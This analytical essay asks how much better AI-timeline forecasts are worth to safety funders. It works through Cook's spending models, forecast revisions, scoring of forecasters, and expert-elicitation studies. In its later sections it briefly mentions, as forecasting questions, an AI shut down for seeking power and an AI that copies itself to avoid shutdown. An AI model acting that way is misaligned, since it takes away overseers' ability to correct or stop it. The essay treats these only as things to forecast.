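Cook also ran an alternative model in which the community manages its capacity instead of its money. Capacity includes people, skills and trust, and initially grows by 40% a year. The community can use it up by "crunching", which produces work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. Cook thought this version was more useful to individuals and teams.

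The table gives the medium-difficulty scores for a funder who is certain of one forecast. S_A is the best schedule if A is true, and S_B is the best if B is true.

| Model and schedule | Score if A is true | Score if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, S_A | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Main model, S_B | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Capacity model, S_A | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Capacity model, S_B | 0.113 | 0.217 |

In the main model, a funder who was sure of B and learns that A is true can raise the score from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. A funder who was sure of A and learns that B is true can raise it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. In the capacity model, Cook puts the corresponding gains at 18% and 45%.

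The summary at the top of Cook's post reverses these figures, giving a 40% gain for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. He probably swapped the two numbers, because the rest of the post agrees with the detailed figures: Cook writes that people who are very confident of short timelines have the most to gain. A reader who read only the summary would conclude that spending too slowly was the greater danger.

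Spending too early is worse than spending too late in this model because the money or capacity would otherwise have grown. The loss is larger in the capacity model because growth is faster there. The gains were greatest when Cook assumed that making AGI safe was hard and the funder was wrongly confident that AGI was close. They were smallest when he assumed that making AGI safe was easy, probably because almost any spending schedule then does well. Changes in credence of less than ten percentage points produced almost no gain.

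### The value before the answer is known

The gains of 20% to 45% come from comparing a funder who is certain of the right forecast with one who is certain of the wrong forecast. A funder deciding whether to pay for research doesn't know which forecast is right and may already be following the right schedule, so these gains overstate the case for timeline research.

Suppose the funder initially thinks forecasts A and B are equally likely to be right. In the main model, S_A averages 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.127 = 0.170, and S_B averages 0.5 × 0.178 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.175. Without further research, the funder does best by choosing S_B. With perfect information, they would follow S_A when A is true and S_B when B is true, for an average of 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.1925. Finding out which forecast is right is therefore worth at most 0.0175, or 10% of the 0.175 expected without research.

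The same calculation for the capacity model gives 0.165 for S_B and 0.1755 with perfect information. Perfect information therefore adds at most 0.0105, about 6%, over S_B, although the headline gain for this model is 45%.

Both numbers are upper bounds because the uninformed funder in this calculation can choose only between S_A and S_B. In Cook's model, the funder could also choose a third schedule, designed for 50-50 odds, which must score at least as well as either of them. If it scored 0.180, perfect information would be worth only 0.0125. Real research can be wrong, so it would be worth even less.

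At other starting credences the bounds are:

| Credence in A | Most the answer could add, main model | Most the answer could add, capacity model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |
| 75% | 6% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% | 5% |

The bound never exceeds about 12% in either model. It peaks at the switch point, a credence of 56% in the main model and 77% in the capacity model.

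The expected gain from timeline research depends on whose odds are used, which is why the table seems to contradict Cook's advice that people convinced of short timelines have the most to gain. A funder who is 90% sure of A expects to gain at most 2% in the main model, because they think they are probably right already. An outsider who thinks the odds are even would expect that funder, who is following something close to S_A, to gain about 13% from learning the truth. Both figures are correct, so the people who would benefit most from timeline research may be the least willing to pay for it, and someone else may have to fund it.

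A 10% gain in score would still be worth roughly $900 million to a funder starting with $4 billion, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. When they varied the size of the starting fund, 10% more money raised the score by about 5%, and 50% more raised it by 22%. By interpolation, raising the score by 10% would take about 22% more money. The conversion is rough because those runs used a steeper success curve than Cook's timeline comparison.

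The bounds cover only the choice between two broad forecasts. Even if B is true, AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2060, so knowing the year would be worth more. Cook and Corlouer's experiments with a "fire alarm", a reliable warning that AGI is a fixed time away, suggest how much more. A six-month warning that let the funder spend 10% of their remaining money raised the score by 36%, and a one-year warning that let them spend 20% raised it by 56%.

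Those two percentages are less reliable than the rest, because the equations use different exponents for spending before and after the alarm. Counting the money in dollars instead of millions of dollars would therefore change the alarm's calculated value, even though the situation is the same. The main results assume no alarm, so they don't have this problem.

### The time it takes to think

In an appendix, Cook also considers the time it takes to work out a better timeline. In the example, someone stops working for a while to think about timelines, changes their mind, and then does more valuable work each year until AGI arrives. They won't regret the pause if the extra value of their later work makes up for the lost output.

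For example, if ten months of thinking makes a person with five years left 20% more productive, they break even. With 15 years left and a 35% improvement, they could spend nearly four years thinking and still break even. People who learn that they have longer than they thought can justify more deliberation because they have more years to use the improvement.

These are again the gains of people who turn out to have been completely wrong. Before doing the research, a person has to average the gain over everything they might conclude, including that they were right. Cook's example is someone with a 60% credence in A who has a 50% chance of moving to 80%, a 25% chance of moving to 20% and a 25% chance of staying at 60%. Weighted by these chances, the new credences still average 60%, as they must.

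If this person can choose only between S_A and S_B in the capacity model, they should follow S_B at 60% and switch to S_A only if they reach 80%. At 80%, S_A scores 0.1368 and S_B scores 0.1338. A 50% chance of gaining 0.003 is worth 0.0015, about 1% of the score they started with. With ten years remaining, that gain would justify about five weeks of thinking, and the 4% gain in the main model would justify nearly five months.

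Cook called the appendix model highly flawed. It also covers only private deliberation, whereas a published study takes time to produce only once but can improve the plans of everyone who reads it.

### Guessed inputs and missing decisions

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He offered the notebook so that other people could enter their own figures. His estimates had wide ranges, such as $1 billion to $15 billion for the starting fund.

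The $4 billion estimate was soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer based it on $32.3 billion of wealth connected with the effective altruism movement, and assumed that roughly 15% would go to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that wealth, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month after their post and a month before Cook's extension. Without his $17 billion, the same 15% comes to $2.3 billion.

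The estimate is now too low for the opposite reason. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued at $112 billion at the November offering price. If they directed 4% of that to AI safety, it would exceed the model's starting fund. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the combined philanthropic assets of Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation at roughly $400 billion. In Cook and Corlouer's model, making the fund ten times larger more than doubles the score and means the money should be spent much faster, so all four scores in Cook's comparison would change.

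The forecasts are also out of date. A put a quarter of its probability on dates before 2025, which have passed without AGI. B comes from a 2022 forecast by Metaculus users, who have since moved their median to about 2033. The two forecasts a funder would want to choose between today are closer together than A and B, so knowing which is right is probably worth less.

Cook noticed in 2022 that the funder in his model could often improve its spending without knowing when advanced AI would arrive. Effective altruist funders were spending at most 3% of their AI money each year. With medium difficulty, the best schedule beat a constant 4% a year by 39% if the median forecast was 2030 and by 15% if it was 2040. Spending faster was therefore right under both forecasts, and it helped more than learning which forecast was true, which was worth at most 10%.

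But that advice depended on the other guesses. When Cook allowed nearly all the inputs to vary, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. He also expected better timelines to be worth less in this version. A funder who doesn't know how hard AI safety is, or how quickly their money will grow, can't tailor a schedule closely to the date even if they know it.

The assumption of a single funder is harder to fix. With several donors, each one's best time to give depends on when the others give. A donor who expects a lot of new money in 2028 has a reason to give now, whatever their timeline. In the model, money grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. Cook and Corlouer accepted that this describes the sudden arrival of rich donors poorly, though early experiments made them doubt that modelling such arrivals would change their advice much.

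They thought the biggest weakness was that the model leaves out safety research paid for by anyone else. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, though delay is one of the main things a funder might want to buy if AGI is close. And it includes the value of a forecast only for deciding when to spend and how to split the money between research and influence. It leaves out the choice of research topics, political allies and careers, some of which depend more on when AGI arrives. The 10% is therefore an upper limit on what better timelines add to a spending schedule, and their total value to a funder could be higher.

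### Other models of when to give

The best spending schedule changes less with the date of AGI if money is still useful afterward. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model in which donors can still use their remaining money if AGI is friendly. The recommended rate is at most about 3% a year if the median date is around 2050 and 5% if it is a decade away, a much smaller change than the one from 12% to 30% in Cook and Corlouer's model. In an earlier draft, the same model assumed that money had no use after AGI, and the recommended spending was much faster, sometimes everything at once. A mistaken timeline therefore does less damage if leftover money keeps its value, so correcting it is worth less.

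A more recent model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), gives a simple rule for individual donors. It assumes that a donor who knew when AI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five or ten years, the donor splits the money equally between a five-year plan and a ten-year plan, giving 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five. If AI arrives after five years, a quarter of the money is still unspent. With a median of seven years and a smoother distribution, the rule suggests giving about 20% in the first year.

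Dickens left out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, thought it reasonable to expect funds that bet on AI to return 50% to 100% a year, which would strongly favour waiting. Dickens usually assumed 5% and replied that a few very good years were no reason to expect more of them. For a donor unsure who is right, the rate of return could matter more than a difference of a few years in AI timelines.

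Other writers disagree with Cook about which mistake is worse. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late, because new organisations need years to earn trust and new staff need time to learn. MacAskill and Taylor, by contrast, thought it would be hard to use tens of billions of dollars well in a very short time, and their Forethought note on short timelines advised funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. If they are right, learning that AGI is two years away would help a large funder less than Cook's model implies, because the model doesn't limit how fast projects can grow.

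In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation from July 2026, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that donors don't need to spend their money before AGI arrives. They expected investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and thought donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. By then, a charity could use AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. MacAskill worried that giving well at a large scale might require years of practical experience, which extra thinking can't replace.

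In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. The charitable funding platform Manifund estimated 30% to 50%. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, explained that other donors' AI shares would grow just as fast. A donor who could provide half of this year's funding could instead wait for their money to grow tenfold and still provide only a small part of a much larger total. Early grants also give organisations time to grow and donors time to learn what works.

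A better forecast would do little to settle this argument. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should give their money away as quickly as possible, while MacAskill expects one too but tells large donors to save. In a comment under the post, Carol N traced the difference to their values. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary so much in quality that reaching one of the best matters more than preventing extinction, and a donor may have more influence over how good the future is once the explosion has begun.

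## How much research narrows the range of dates

By Cook's figures, a funder who considers two forecasts equally likely would gain at most 10% from learning for certain which was right. Research never gives certainty, so its value depends on how close it comes. Published estimates have moved by years, sometimes within a few months, but a median can move a long way without the range around it narrowing.

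### Why the estimates moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI researcher survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so the researchers were probably reacting to progress in AI rather than to advances in forecasting. The organisers also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so part of the change may come from asking different people.

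Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole shift between the two rounds. The rounds asked very similar questions, so framing is unlikely to explain that shift, but it does make the 2047 figure uncertain by a decade or so, apart from any disagreement about AI. Analysts also have to turn the answers into a curve. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that it takes judgement both to fit a distribution to each set and to combine the results.

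The AI Futures Project gives more detailed reasons for its revisions. When Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2028 in April 2026, Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both relied on the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. A new version of the measure showed faster growth, and the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

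A rough calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. In April the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, it has to double 12 times to reach his old requirement of three years of work, which takes 66 months at his old doubling time. Reaching his new requirement of one year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at his new doubling time. The change in doubling time accounts for 18 months of the 24-month difference, and the lower requirement accounts for the other six. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it lets the trend speed up. Lifland's median moved about as far without the lower requirement, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered most. New models, better measurement and further analysis all contributed to the change in doubling time, but the group didn't say how much each contributed.

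In August the group mainly improved its modelling. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or how much the trend will accelerate before reaching it, so the group added two more methods, one using coding uplift and one using AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasts became only slightly earlier, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

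Their ranges still differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They worked together with the same model and much the same evidence, so most of the difference must have come from their judgement about the model's inputs. The agreement between methods was also weaker evidence than it looked, because all three fed into one model and an error elsewhere in that model would affect all of them.

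Less than three months later, the model turned out to have badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

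All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This is the clearest case of a measurement changing a forecast, because METR's report was about something already happening inside one company. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The arithmetic that gives 1.7 would then put AI's contribution at a speedup of between about 1.2 and 2.4. The group published quickly, warned that its modelling might contain errors, and couldn't say firmly why the August model had failed. Its new methods gave dates from February 2027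 to mid-2028.

Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI had already moved later during 2025, and in April it moved about a year and a half earlier. Some of his revisions must have moved the estimate further from the true date, though nobody knows yet which ones. By November, the group's estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### How short-range forecasts scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

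Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
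| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | The *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
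| Date when AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress on the two tests than most people did, so the typical forecast missed by more than his. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

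He traced his early errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. He could have fixed the second with data he already had, which is encouraging for research, but he had to wait to learn whether the new trend would continue.

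Forecasts made about a year ahead look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 that turned out to be somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

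Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had resolved from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts also failed to beat it, though it was much more accurate than the individuals were. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helped the formula, but a new study still has to improve on a simple trend line.

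### Why a good score may not mean a good date

A trend can give nearly correct forecasts for months and still give the wrong arrival date. Kokotajlo's old doubling time was 5.5 months, and his new one is 4 months. Starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours, these give horizons of 3.2 and 4.2 hours after six months, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy measurements. But the old doubling time gives a horizon of one working year after 57 months, and the new one after 42. Even a forecaster with exactly the right trend would need to know what horizon the milestone requires to predict the date.

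LEAP's latest results show how loosely people connect benchmarks to arrival dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median date for it was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. They also gave a 20% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive this century, which moves their median to the late 2050s if included.

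Some of the distance comes from the definition of AGI, which required it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and required most of the panel to agree that it existed. But the panel was also slow to change its forecasts. Over nine months of fast progress, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those months may have contained little evidence about 2040, but given how Todd scored the superforecasters, it seems at least as likely that they were updating too slowly.

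In the 2022 tournament, people with good short-range records did not agree about the long term, so everyone else had no consensus to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and forecasts of various long-term risks. Those forecasts were about catastrophes rather than arrival dates, but they are among the few direct tests of whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range forecasts to trust.

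Sarma and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a lack of validation. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Influential models tend to come from a single team, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. Benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best systems all score near the top, and some developers train for the tests.

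People can also misjudge how useful AI is to them when asked directly. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to be cautious about the staff surveys behind some estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, though the trial used tools from early 2025.

Their review rates the robustness of specific date predictions as "low", and that of compute trends, investment and the general movement towards earlier dates as "high". The ratings cover how consistent and independent the evidence is, so a low one doesn't mean the dates are wrong. But a funder deciding whether AI is more likely to come in 2029 or 2033 has to rely on the evidence rated low.

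### The disagreement that remains

Experts' forecasts are still far apart after a year of surprisingly fast progress. In March, Ord's Forethought essay gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median as 2032, for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. The researcher Ege Erdil's median was 2045, for the full automation of remote work. Since 2023 Erdil's forecast had moved earlier and Kokotajlo's later, but their medians were still about 15 years apart, for slightly different milestones. In November Lifland and colleagues each gave at least a 35% chance of AGI before 2028, while the LEAP experts had given about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Some of the gap arises because the LEAP panel answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic, and because its definition required AGI to be on sale at a limited cost.

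Ord argues that lasting disagreement of this kind calls for a broad distribution. If equally well-informed people disagree with you, they will be closer to the truth about half the time, and a narrow forecast gives that possibility almost no weight. They also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Most of them have broad distributions themselves.

Weighting experts equally makes sense only if their forecasts have been about equally accurate so far. The recent scores are a reason to trust people who expected slow progress only a little less, since short-range accuracy seems to be weak evidence of long-range judgement. Changing the weights also affects the combined forecast less than one might expect. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and another gives 30%, the equally weighted average is 55%. A study that made the first forecaster twice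 as credible as the second would raise the average only to 63%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the working paper on LEAP's early results, attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. If research persuaded all the experts to adopt a middle view without making any of them surer, about half the variation would remain.

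Politics could make dates harder to predict even as the technical evidence improves. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI's course will depend increasingly on politics, economics and culture, where forecasters have a worse record. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and gave roughly the right size for the largest training run of 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, but he accepts that he mostly got the propaganda wrong. *AI 2027* has been roughly right about technology so far, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete with one another.

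Two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample, but the revenue forecasts that were too low give the economic part of the argument some independent support. Nardo's point also matters for anyone using the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose technical research raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2030, assuming no slowdown, from 60% to 70%. If there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI past 2030, the overall estimate rises only from 36% to 42%.

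### How accurate a new study could be

In the example of the Fast and Slow plans, a study's accuracy was how often it correctly predicted whether AI would arrive soon or late. Forecasters can estimate a proposed study's accuracy from how much its results would probably change their forecast.

Let *r* be the typical size of that revision divided by the spread of the forecaster's current distribution, with both measured as standard deviations. If both follow a bell curve and the forecaster reads the evidence correctly, the study will be right about whether AI arrives before or after the current median with probability

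1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where the angle is in radians. The spread that remains afterwards is √(1 − *r*²) of the original.

| Typical revision, as a share of the spread (*r*) | Study is right | Spread that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 71% |

Timelines have long right tails, so revisions are better measured as ratios than as numbers of years. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for the automated coder were about 5, 15 and 44 months away. Each is roughly three times the one before, which makes one standard deviation a factor of about 2.3. A study that settled the doubling time of coding uplift might shorten his simple forecast from 21 months to 15, a factor of 1.4. If revisions of that size are typical, *r* is about 0.4 and the study would be right 63% of the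 time. Ord's range of 3 to 100 years is much wider, so with the same proportional revision the study would be right about 58% of the time.

A study that is right 75% of the time would have to remove half the variance, as much as getting all of LEAP's experts to agree would remove. The METR report may have moved Kokotajlo's forecast by about one standard deviation. But someone funding a study can't count on a result that the forecasters gave less than a 4% chance.

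A good new study would therefore probably be right 55% to 65% of the time about whether AI will come soon or late. With the payoffs in the Fast and Slow example, that accuracy is worth between 0.14 and 0.82, compared with 3.2 for perfect information. These values are approximate because the example starts from a 40% chance of "soon", while the formula assumes even odds. The accuracy would be lower for a decision that depends on a different milestone from the one studied. For example, a precise measurement of coding automation is less informative about when AI will change the job market or how governments will respond.

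## Which questions would move the estimate most

A good new study would probably be right only 55% to 65% of the time about whether AI is coming soon, but this depends a lot on what the study asks. Researchers can compare questions before anyone has answered them by asking forecasters how likely each answer is and how much it would change their minds.

Let U be the event that forecasters ultimately care about, and let *c* be a "yes" answer to some nearer question. Each forecaster gives three numbers: the chance of U, the chance of *c*, and the chance of U if *c* happens. These determine the chance of U after a "no", because the two possible new estimates must average to the old one. The question's score is

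VOI = P(*c*) · D(P(U | *c*), P(U)) + P(not *c*) · D(P(U | not *c*), P(U))

where D measures how far a new estimate *q* is from an old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* · ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

A question whose answer would settle U for certain gets the highest possible score. Dividing a question's score by that maximum gives a percentage. A score of 5% means the forecaster expects the answer to remove a twentieth of their uncertainty about U.

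### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than the popular ones on forecasting platforms. Its U was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, not the arrival of AGI, so its scores don't show which questions would best narrow a timeline. The same method would also work for the date of AGI's arrival.

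The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot, starting with events by about 2030 and then moving to later dates. The chain of events and updated probabilities is the "conditional tree". The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews, with detailed rules for deciding the answers.

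Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers to help choose which questions deserved more thought. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes each on 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also answered some of the questions. The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

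The table gives average scores for the superforecasters' five best questions, the experts' best one, and the one closest to a question about timelines.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Will AI shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs by 2030? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
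| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Will developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power? | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Will experts think by 2030 that a pathogen able to cause extinction will be feasible and fairly cheap? | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Will there still be no AGI in 2070 that passes tests of alignment? | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Will machines match human intelligence before 2040? (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

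Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average (*p* = 0.025). For later dates they scored eleven times as high, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The interview questions were likely to have some advantage, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and the platform questions about AI making films or playing chess weren't written to predict extinction.

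The scores of particular questions are sensitive to individual answers. The top question ranked first because of one person's strong opinion. In another case, one superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of essential services, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That gives the question a score of 25% for that person, while the other seven average only about 0.5%. Without this answer, the overall advantage of the 2030 interview questions would fall from nine times to roughly six times.

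The one-minute forecasts may also have eliminated better questions. As a check, the team randomly chose one of the low-ranked 2030 questions to keep, which was about AI buying goods by itself. It ranked second among the 2030 questions based on the experts' answers.

For the experts, questions about later dates (average score 5.9%) were much more informative than questions about 2030 (0.63%). The experts' best question was whether anyone will have built an aligned AGI by 2070, but it is of little practical use because a funder can't wait that long for the answer.

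The last row is the most relevant to timelines. The superforecasters thought there was about an even chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but their average estimate of the probability of extinction was the same if they assumed this would happen. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to study timelines to estimate this risk. The four experts who answered the question thought the date mattered a good deal more.

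### A large change in belief can be worth nothing

McCaslin and colleagues' "value of information" measures how far a forecast is likely to move. Unlike the economists' measure of the same name, it leaves out what anyone would do differently as a result.

The organisation choosing between the Fast and Slow plans initially puts the chance that AI arrives soon at 40%, and should switch from Slow to Fast if that rises above about 43%. Suppose it can pay for an answer to only one of two questions.

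The first question is whether current methods face a fundamental obstacle. There is an 8% chance that they do, and learning this would lower the chance of "soon" from 40% to 10%. Learning that they don't would raise it to 42.6%. The second question is whether a particular trend is running slightly faster or slower than expected. The two answers are equally likely and would move the estimate to 44% or 36%.

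| | Fundamental obstacle | Speed of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Possible new estimates | 10% or 42.6% | 44% or 36% |
| Score for movement in belief | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Best plan after each answer | Slow or Slow | Fast or Slow |
| Value to the organisation | 0 | 0.08 |

The first question scores nearly six times as high, but the organisation would choose Slow whatever the answer. The second could change the plan. At 44%, Fast averages 7.76 and Slow 7.60, so a 50% chance of gaining 0.16 is worth 0.08. That is still far less than the 3.2 that perfect information would be worth.

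An organisation with a switch point of 25% would rank the two questions in the opposite order. If answering a question moves forecasts a lot, some reader's forecast will probably cross their switch point, so the movement score is a reasonable guide for researchers who publish for many readers. A funder with one decision to make should work out its switch point first.

### How little the best questions would settle

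The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports an attempt to find questions that would bring two opposing groups closer together. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, debated and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

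The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Answering one of the best questions they found would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

One of the questions that would move the estimate most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimate. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. People discuss near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability much more often, but questions about these would move the estimate little.

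Both groups would also change their views if their own peers did. Peers' opinions are therefore a good predictor of what someone will believe, but studying them is a poor use of research money because the peers still need some evidence of their own.

Several answers together could have a larger effect. In a follow-up to the conditional trees study, seven superforecasters considered every combination of four of the best questions. They would multiply their estimate of the risk by 10.7 if all four bad events happened, and by 0.3 if none did. But a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't expect to move far. If they thought there was more than a one in ten chance that evidence would raise their estimate to 1%, that estimate should already be above 0.1%. Estimates of AGI by 2035 are mostly well above zero, so ordinary evidence can move them further.

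The date of AGI explained little of the disagreement about risk. The concerned group and the sceptics both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Research on what happens between those two milestones might do more to resolve their disagreement than research on when the first will be reached.

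### A few assumptions can decide the date

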